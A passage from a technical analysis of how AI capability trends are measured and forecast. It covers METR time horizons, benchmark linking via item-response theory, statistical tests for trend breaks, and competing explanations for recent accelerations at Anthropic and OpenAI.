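The interval extends further upwards when a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Some resamples contain few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, so its success rate stays above 50% even on the longest tasks, and the curve reaches 50% only at lengths beyond any task in the suite. The lower limit is more certain because the suite has many more tasks of medium length. Adding long tasks narrows the interval, as the two rows for Opus 4.5 show. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in version 1.0, and the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the horizon to 2.3 times.

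Within months, models had caught up with the test suite again. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned about measurements above 16 hours. A forecaster who discards these measurements will flatten the trend, because they come from the strongest models. It is better to treat them as lower limits, meaning that a model's horizon is probably above some value, by an unknown amount.

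### How the analysis changes the level

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep slopes. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published the same month, METR looked for other modelling choices that might affect horizons as much. It mainly used Opus 4.6, because that model's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

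| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the 34 public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | 36% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 38 minutes) |
| Correct for noise and leave out public tasks | 55% lower for Opus 4.6 (5 hours 20 minutes) |

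The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve makes such failures extremely improbable, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

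METR compared curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. Curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, and they put Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

The 80% horizon has a related problem, which METR described in a January 2026 note. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately, and better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. For example, if a successor to Opus 4.6 did better on the longest tasks and the fit changed from a horizon of 12 hours with a slope of 0.6 to 16 hours with a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon would fall from about 70 minutes to 60. Under a safety policy with a threshold at 80% reliability, the new model could appear further from the threshold than its predecessor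 even though it was at least as good on every task.

Leaving out the public tasks matters mainly because of five machine-learning research tasks that METR's suite takes from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0 and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had success rates between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at optimisation problems. Even so, a few of the suite's 228 tasks largely determine whether Opus 4.6 was above or below a threshold of eight hours.

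Noise in the human times is harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses come within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so they are probably shorter than listed, and horizons near the top of the range are too long. To correct for this, METR adds extra noise to the times, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The resulting estimate is rough. In the simulations, doubling the noise raised the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%, and METR can't rule out any correction between 0 and 60%.

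All of these estimates fall within or near the published interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the alternatives in the table all lower the horizons of the newest models, and the correction for noise has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. If the bias is real, a trend line that ends near saturation is too high and too steep at its end, and both errors make the predicted crossing too early.

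### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on the same 228 tasks. In their main statistical model, AI model $j$ succeeds on task $i$ with log-odds

$$\alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

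where $\alpha_j$ is the AI model's ability, $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty and $T_i$ is its human time. The function $f$ must rise with human time, but the data determine its shape.

They also allow for dependence between repeated runs. If runs were independent, an AI model's runs on a task would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so six runs on one task provide much less evidence than one run on each of six tasks.

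$f$ is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, as noted in the previous section. Human time barely predicts difficulty in that range, so a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon several times over. Nguyen and Fithian tested their fit by predicting results on task families left out of the fitting. It did better than a logistic curve with a common slope on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. The two approaches nearly agree for the strongest models, so the finding changes estimates of past horizons more than current ones.

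METR's chart may measure ability well but give only approximate values in hours, which further complicates thresholds stated in hours. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates $\alpha_j$ to match METR's published horizons, the two series were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$). The rescaled estimates were closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own refitted horizons were.

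Those labels are least reliable for the thresholds that matter most. Nobody has measured $f$ for tasks longer than about 30 hours in this suite, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could be unusually flat or steep there. Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the current rate. With the same growth in ability, it would take under four months if each doubling in that range adds only half as much difficulty as earlier ones did, and 15 months if each adds twice as much.

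### Why a stable slope is not enough

METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. This accounts for tasks that only a few people attempted and tasks that nobody completed, whose times are estimates.

The intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. METR's correction for noise lowered the horizons, so it is unclear even whether the estimates are too high or too low.

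The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even the systematic error that would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 does not change the doubling time, because it moves every point by the same distance on a logarithmic scale.

The crossing date depends on both the current level of the trend and its slope. Suppose the time horizon is five hours and the threshold is 167 hours, which is 5.06 doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, the wait is 663 days. A 10% error in the doubling time changes this by 66 days, while an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level, or 1.2 doublings, changes it by 157 days. The two errors have the same effect when the threshold is 12 doublings away, which from five hours is a task of about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. For any nearer threshold, this error in the level matters more than the error in the slope, although the slope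 gets most of the attention.

ErnestScribbler also identifies a bias that could change the slope, but the public data can't test for it. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, a typical expert would need longer for those tasks than the records show, and the measured horizons would be too short for recent models but about right for older ones. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one.

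### The same models on a new suite

The change from version 1.0 of METR's suite to version 1.1 in January 2026 is the best available test of how replacing tasks affects a trend. METR removed 15 of the 170 old tasks, revised 53 and added 73. It then reran 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

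METR places new tasks on the same scale as the old ones by how long each takes a human. An eight-hour task counts as eight hours in either version of the test suite, so METR doesn't need to adjust one set of scores to match the other. This works only if the times are right, and most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates.

METR lists both estimates for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
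|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new version of the test suite, the estimates fell for weak models and rose for strong ones, which widened the gap between them. A straight line fitted to the seven pairs of estimates gives 1.26 doublings on the new version for each doubling on the old. Almost every new estimate still lies within the old confidence interval, and the average change on a logarithmic scale is close to zero.

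The doubling time for models since 2023 changed by the same ratio, from 165 days to 131. The wait for the 5.06 doublings from 5 to 167 hours falls from 835 days to 663. The predicted crossing moves almost six months closer, although the models are the same. If each calculation starts from its own version's horizon for Opus 4.5, the waits are 846 and 650 days, and the gap grows to six and a half months.

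METR also switched evaluation software at the same time, but this seems to explain little of the change. When it ran three models on the new tasks, each model's horizon was nearly the same with either program.

The new doubling time is just inside the old version's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. However, METR points out that this interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so the result is weaker evidence that they agree. METR concludes that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the two versions measure slightly different trends. It considers the new version an improvement.

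The trend since 2019 hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days in both versions. But METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used the old ones in both calculations. The estimates for both GPT-4 models fell by a third or more on the new suite. If those for the three oldest models would also have fallen, the long-run trend on the new suite is steeper than the one calculated from the combined data.

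### How item-response theory links benchmarks

Most benchmarks don't come with human times, so their scores need another link. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses models that have taken more than one benchmark. The calculation has three steps:

1. Epoch AI arranges the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty. The scores in its 2025 paper fill only about a fifth of the table.
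2. It assigns each model an unknown capability $C$, and each benchmark an unknown difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$. It then finds the values that bring the S-curve from the first section as close as possible to all the observed scores at once.
3. It fixes the scale by giving two models set values. This is necessary because adding ten points to every $C$ and $D$ leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every $C$ and $D$ while halving every slope.

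To see how the link works, suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.2, and the old one has a difficulty of 130. An early model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 130. A middle model scores 88% on it, so its capability is 140. The middle model scores only 12% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 150. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark therefore has a capability of 150, which is 20 points above the early model's, although the two never took the same test.

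All estimates from the new benchmark now depend on the middle model's scores, and they are much less reliable if that model has nearly saturated the old benchmark. A score of 97% places the model 17 points above the old benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99% places it 23 points above. An error of two percentage points, perhaps from a few wrong answers in the key, would therefore shift the new benchmark and every later model by almost six points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress.

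### Suites with few models or tasks in common

If two benchmarks have no models in common, directly or through other benchmarks, the data don't determine how they relate to each other. The analyst can shift one set of models up or down the scale without making any prediction worse.

With one shared model, an analyst can work out the new benchmark's difficulty only if its slope is already known. In the example, the middle model's score of 12% fits a difficulty of 150 with a slope of 0.2, but it fits 145 with a slope of 0.4 or 160 with a slope of 0.1 equally well. The later model's capability could then be anywhere from 145 to 160, a range equal to more than a year of progress. Adding a second shared model with a different capability gives the slope. METR's change of suite shows why the slope matters, because an analyst who had matched the two versions by their average shift would have seen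 almost no difference between them.

Using more shared models reduces the error if their deviations are independent, but it helps less if newer models are all unusually good at one kind of task. If the shared models all had the strength in optimisation that METR saw in Opus 4.6, a new benchmark full of optimisation problems would look easier than it is, and other models' capabilities would be underestimated from their scores on it.

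Errors also accumulate along a chain of benchmarks. If each replacement adds an independent error of two points, four replacements leave an error of four points between the first benchmark and the last, or more than three months of progress. A threshold set on the first benchmark becomes less precise with each replacement, even if the error in each link is small.

Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates these errors. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. In general, a Bayesian method includes uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty and slope in the capability estimate of every AI model tested on it. A model poorly linked to the others then gets a wide interval instead of a misleadingly exact score. Direct comparisons also help because any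 error two models share cancels out of the difference between their scores.

METR's approach of linking through human time is also difficult because timing people on tasks that take several weeks is slow and expensive. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a capability index called MCI as well as time horizons.

### Does capability need equal units?

Even perfect links between test suites would not answer an objection in Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that progress is slowing, compare the sizes of improvements, so they need a scale with equal units. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale, because every available measure is related to capability without being identical to it. A small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability,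 or the reverse. A higher score is still some evidence that a model is better, so the measures can roughly rank models.

Order is enough to recognise a crossing, as the first section noted. To see why, let $g$ be any function that always increases, such as a logarithm. Then

$$X(t) \ge L \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(X(t)) \ge g(L)$$

so the first time the level reaches the threshold is the same on both scales. The same holds for the probability of a crossing by any given date, provided the forecaster converts the whole model of progress along with the scale.

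However, the threshold has to be adjusted when the scale changes. Suppose a policy had set its threshold at a horizon of 100 minutes. On version 1.0 of METR's suite, the first model above it was Grok 4, which METR added in July 2025 with a horizon of 109 minutes. On version 1.1, o3 had already crossed it in April with 121 minutes. The two versions rank the seven models in the table in the same order, but 100 minutes marks a lower level of capability on version 1.1. If the policy had named a reference model or a list of tasks instead of a number, the threshold could have been converted to the new version.

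When a forecast extends a straight line, a curved change of scale alters the predicted date. A change from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't, because it only shifts the scale and multiplies it by a constant. Suppose the time horizon was 3.5 minutes three years ago and is five hours now, and let $d$ be the number of doublings above one minute. The table shows the results of extending a straight line through these two readings on three scales, all of which rank the models in the same order.

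| Scale on which progress is steady | Wait until 10 hours | Wait until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{d}$ (later doublings are smaller steps) | 4 months | 18 months |
| $d$ (all doublings are equal) | 6 months | 28 months |
| $d^2$ (later doublings are larger steps) | 10 months | 61 months |

The crossing dates predicted on the scales differ by six months for a threshold one doubling away and by three and a half years for the more distant one. Lewis's objection is therefore weak against a claim that a model has crossed a threshold, but strong against a predicted crossing date several doublings away.

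One reply is that forecasters only need a scale on which past progress was steady and will stay steady, even if its units aren't equal in any deeper sense, and that they can look for one in the data. Such a scale is hard to identify from METR's readings. Halfway between the two readings above, the three scales predict horizons of 22, 32 and 62 minutes. METR's intervals typically cover a factor of two in each direction, so a single reading there would not reliably tell the scales apart. Many readings together do better, and METR's original data clearly favoured an exponential over a straight line in hours. The remaining alternatives are harder to distinguish. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the version 1.1 data with an item-response model. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past,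 but their forecasts differed greatly.

Another reply uses Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale, on which one more unit of ability multiplies an AI model's odds of success by the same factor on every task. This makes the units equal, and METR's horizons follow the scale closely. But the equality is an assumption of the item-response model behind the scale, and researchers can check it only on tasks they have. It also concerns only the odds of passing a test, so a unit that raises an AI model's success rate on a dangerous task from 1% to 3% may matter far less, or far more, than one that raises it from 50% to 75%.

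Temperature is measured in equal units, and climate scientists also have a reason from physics to expect it to rise roughly steadily while emissions follow a given path. No comparable theory explains why AI progress should be steady when measured in doublings of the time tasks take humans, so the evidence for that scale is that the past trend has been straight on it.

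## Statistical tests for a change in the rate of progress

A straight line through past scores predicts the right crossing date only if the rate of progress stays constant. It may not, so forecasters check the data for trend breaks, which are lasting changes in that rate. They have reported several since 2024, and each one changes the predicted dates. However, a short run of unusually strong models can look much like a real break, and even a real break may have a cause that won't last.

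### One line or two

The usual test fits the readings twice, first with a single line and then with two lines that meet at a break date $\tau$:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit does not by itself show that the slope changed. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compared the two fits on METR's time horizons, and a commenter pointed out that an analyst can always use the extra parameter to fit the last point exactly.

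Statisticians deal with this by charging for each parameter. A common charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for normally distributed errors is

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the readings and the fitted trend, and $k$ is the number of parameters. The better trend is the one with the lower BIC. With 18 readings, two extra parameters lower the BIC only if they reduce the RSS by more than 27%.

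Eighteen models set a new overall record on Epoch AI's public capability index between March 2023 (GPT-4) and June 2026 (Claude Fable 5).

| Trend fitted to the 18 records | Parameters | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 167 | 45.8 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 31 | 21.3 |
| Two lines with a jump in September 2024 | 5 | 19 | 15.7 |

The best fit has a jump in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, followed by a steeper slope. A single line fits much worse. If the lines before and after the change have to meet, the best fit bends by about March 2024, six months too early, because the later line can reach the higher level only by starting sooner. This may be why the detector in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also uses lines that meet, put the break in April 2024.

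### Searching for the break date

A forecaster who knows in advance when a break might have happened can test that date alone. More often, the forecaster sees a bend in the chart and tests its date. Random scatter nearly always produces a bend somewhere, and this procedure picks the largest one.

Choosing the date of a suspected break after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a long record has evenly spaced readings, independent normal errors and no break. A test at one date fixed in advance, with the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors for the change of slope, raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the forecaster instead picks the most striking date from the middle 70% of the record, the false-alarm rate can be as high as 19%. To bring it back to 5%, the cut-off has to rise to about 2.5 standard errors. Repeating the test after every release, or on several benchmarks,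 adds more chances of a false alarm.

The 13 records in Epoch AI's index since September 2024 give borderline evidence of a change in slope. The best fit with two joined lines puts the break in late October 2025, when the slope rises from 12.6 to 17.3 points a year. This model has a lower BIC than a single line (4.9 against 6.7) if the break date is treated as known. But the date was estimated from the data, so it should count as a parameter, which raises the BIC to 7.4 and makes the single line preferable. The change in slope is only about two standard errors from zero.

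*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detector on simulated benchmark scores. The detector fits two joined lines to the frontier, estimates the break date, and reports an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. When the simulated rate of progress doubled, the detector usually detected the change within two to three months. When the rate stayed constant, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

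At that rate, if one period in ten contained a real doubling and the detector caught every one, only 23% of its alarms would be real. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggests that better time-series methods could reduce the errors. In the simulations, noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times its normal level made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold or eightfold acceleration took nearly as long to detect as a doubling.

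On the real scores up to late 2025, the detector found that the slope had risen from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This is just under the cut-off, so the detector would have missed the best-documented break so far, even though it also gives many false alarms.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight trend shapes

A forecaster can judge a trend by how well it would have predicted later results, rather than by how well it fits past ones. Epoch AI tested eight candidate shapes this way in an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a trend with at most one break chosen by BIC, and five curves that keep getting steeper, the steepest of which is a hyperbola.

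The researchers fitted each shape to the early part of the data and measured its errors on the later part, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. They decided beforehand to rank the shapes mainly by their average error on predictions up to six months ahead.

| Measure | Best forecasts up to six months ahead | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Strong |
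| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Strong |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Strong |
| WeirdML V2, a coding test | One line | None |

On the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other steepening curves forecast nearly as well as this pattern, so Epoch AI could not choose a single growth rate. Moss had the same difficulty with METR's time horizons.

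The winning shape also had the advantage of not having to search for a break date, because it splits models by type, which is known at release. But the researchers probably thought of the split only because they had seen progress speed up when reasoning models arrived. No forecaster could have used the line for reasoning models in the summer of 2024, because it had no points yet. The result is better evidence of what happened in 2024 than of anyone's chance of predicting the next break.

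The three measures that accelerated are all concentrated in programming and mathematics, so they do not confirm the acceleration independently. Computers can check answers in these fields, which lets developers train models intensively by trial and error. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so a break there would be hard to detect. If a danger threshold involves a skill that is hard to check automatically, the trend toward it may not have sped up.

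### The slopes around Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports the model's test results. It introduced the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with those of the public index. Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its record-setting models, placing the break at each of the three preceding models in turn. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the break.

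The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists the slopes for two of the breaks. The table applies them to a threshold 10 points away.

| Break placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Wait for 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break, earlier trend continues | 15.5 | 15.5 | 7.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 1.8 months |

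A safeguard that takes four months to build would be ready almost four months early in the first row and about two months late in the last. The last two rows use the same scores and differ only in where the analyst puts the break.

The slope of 67.4 depends on very little evidence. Only one new model, Mythos Preview, came after Opus 4.6, and it appeared 61 days later. The gap is so short that each point of error in the Mythos Preview score changes the slope by six points a year. That error could be large, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few remained to measure its score precisely. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

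To check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out, Anthropic recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release. It also warned that nobody knew whether the new slope would continue.

Mythos Preview looked less unusual on the public index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161 and considers even that slightly too high. Epoch AI's later trend line was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, with a 90% range of about 157 to 164 for a new record-setting model, so 161 was an ordinary result. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks than the public index does. However, the 161 estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent measurement.

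Todd also argues that one model should barely change the best estimate of a trend, and the following months bore this out. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line. By November, METR's fit to Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points a year. That is well below the slope of 67.4 and almost exactly the slope from the break at Opus 4.5, so only the more modest acceleration lasted.

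### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That later fit comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

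Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, the index would cross a threshold 10 points away in 4.1 months, with a range of 2.8 to 5.2 months across the interval. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, which widens the range to between 2.7 and 7.0 months. The analyst's choices therefore add more uncertainty than statistical error does, mostly towards a later crossing.

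METR's ratio falls from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The possible second break in Epoch AI's records, from 12.6 to 17.3 points a year in October 2025, is also an increase by a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that its two ratios differ because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The industry-wide ratio is more relevant for a threshold that any developer could cross first.

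dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the points well. On that reading, part of the apparent acceleration has already happened and won't recur. From the same starting level, a threshold 10 points away would take 4.8 months to reach instead of 4.1, and the difference would grow with the distance.

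Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Readers can still examine the benchmark ratio, but by itself it is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near-tripling.

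### A sevenfold break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, when it proposed using this measure to set limits on AI development. The test text came from OpenAI's own code and was the same for every model, which avoids having to link different test suites.

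*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to 13 of these models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Choosing the break date by searching the data matters less here than in the earlier examples, because random scatter around a steady line rarely produces a sevenfold change. But the second line covers at most nine months of releases, so its exact slope is uncertain.

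The loss can't be used directly to calculate when a capability will cross a threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan still considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

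Capability indices do not show a matching break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December 2026, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text while working on a problem. This difference affects benchmark scores but not loss. For example, if the newest models predict text much better but gain less from long chains of reasoning, their loss would drop sharply while their benchmark scores stayed on trend. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

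### Three explanations for the breaks

Some researchers believe AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

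Seven months earlier, Anthropic had denied that AI caused the bend at Mythos Preview. Its researchers attributed the gains they could identify to human work, and when colleagues followed up early reports of major contributions by the model, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. Anthropic also noted that a model's score reflects the help its developers had from earlier models, not from the model itself. The two positions are compatible because Mythos Preview could not have caused the earlier bend but may have helped to build the models that METR assessed in the autumn.

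Making researchers more productive may not speed up overall progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If progress grows as a power of productivity, this implies an exponent of 0.19, so fourfold productivity speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the factor is about 1.75, which implies an exponent of 0.4. Greenblatt also doubts the survey and, according to Todd, puts the real productivity gain at a factor of about 1.6. With an exponent of 0.4, that would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

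*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation, which involves no AI assistance. It argues that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, when the company began large-scale training in reasoning, which OpenAI did in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The industry seems to have accelerated twice because OpenAI led the field after the first speed-up and Anthropic led it after the second.

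Epoch AI's scores fit the timing in nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by 22.4 points a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI's best score jumped in September 2024 and then rose fairly steadily, by 14.8 points a year until August 2025 and by 16.5 points a year from then until April 2026. OpenAI's staff could also use AI coding tools in late 2025, so those tools alone don't obviously explain why only Anthropic sped up so much. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its scores began rising faster. nostalgebraist's account works only if large-scale training of such models came much later than the first one.

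Reasoning training can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because the loss doesn't depend on that stage. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then solved the problem and applied the improvements all at once, with computing power it had not been able to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and March is right after the break. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

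The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss will soon return to roughly its old slope, and a forecaster who extends the new one will predict crossings too early. If reasoning training reached Anthropic late, the company's current rate should continue, but there is no reason to expect it to double again. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as AI improves, as in the models of self-accelerating progress described earlier. More than one explanation can be true, since they partly concern different companies and measures. The next few AI models will help show which are right, but a forecaster who has to advise on a safeguard now can't wait for them.

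### Forecasting when the rate may change

A forecaster who can't decide between two trends can use both and weight them by how well the data support them. BIC provides approximate weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\text{BIC}_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\text{BIC}_j/2}}$$

For Epoch AI's 13 records since September 2024, a single line gets 59% of the weight and two joined lines with a break in October 2025 get 41%. As of June 2026, the single line would reach 176 points, equivalent to a time horizon of one working month, in early June 2027. The second joined line would reach it in mid-March 2027.

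It is better to average the probabilities than the two dates, because averaging the dates would hide the disagreement between them. With the volatility of 4.4 points from the earlier first-passage example, the chance of a crossing within nine months is 23% if the rate never changed and 55% if it did. Giving the break a weight of 41% makes the average 36%. Someone with outside evidence about the cause of the break can adjust that weight. METR's work at Anthropic, for example, is a reason to raise it.

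Both trends assume that the current rate will continue, whatever happened in the past. To allow for future breaks, a forecaster can let the drift itself vary:

$$dX = m\,dt + s\,dW_1, \qquad dm = q\,dW_2$$

Here $X$ is the underlying level, $m$ is the drift, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent Brownian motions. The parameter $q$ controls how quickly the rate wanders. After $t$ years, the variance of the level around its expected path is

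$$s^2 t + \frac{q^2 t^3}{3}$$

The second term, which comes from changes in the drift, starts small but grows much faster than the first, because a change in the rate keeps adding to the level for as long as it lasts. Epoch AI's frontier rises by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. One change of that size in the 3.2 years of records suggests that $q$, the volatility of the drift, is about 4.4 points a year per square-root year. With that value and a volatility of 4.4 in the level, the standard deviation of the level is 5.1 points one year ahead and 15.2 points three years ahead, compared with 4.4 and 7.6 if the drift is constant. At 14 points a year, the three-year figures correspond to a standard deviation in the crossing date of about thirteen months instead of six and a half. A varying drift therefore hardly matters for a threshold less than a year away,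 but it matters more than the random variation in progress for one several years away.

The breaks in AI progress look sudden, whereas a wandering drift changes gradually. A forecaster can instead add breaks at random dates to simulated paths like those described earlier, and draw a new rate of progress at each break. If breaks come once every three years on average, the chance of at least one in the next year is 28%.

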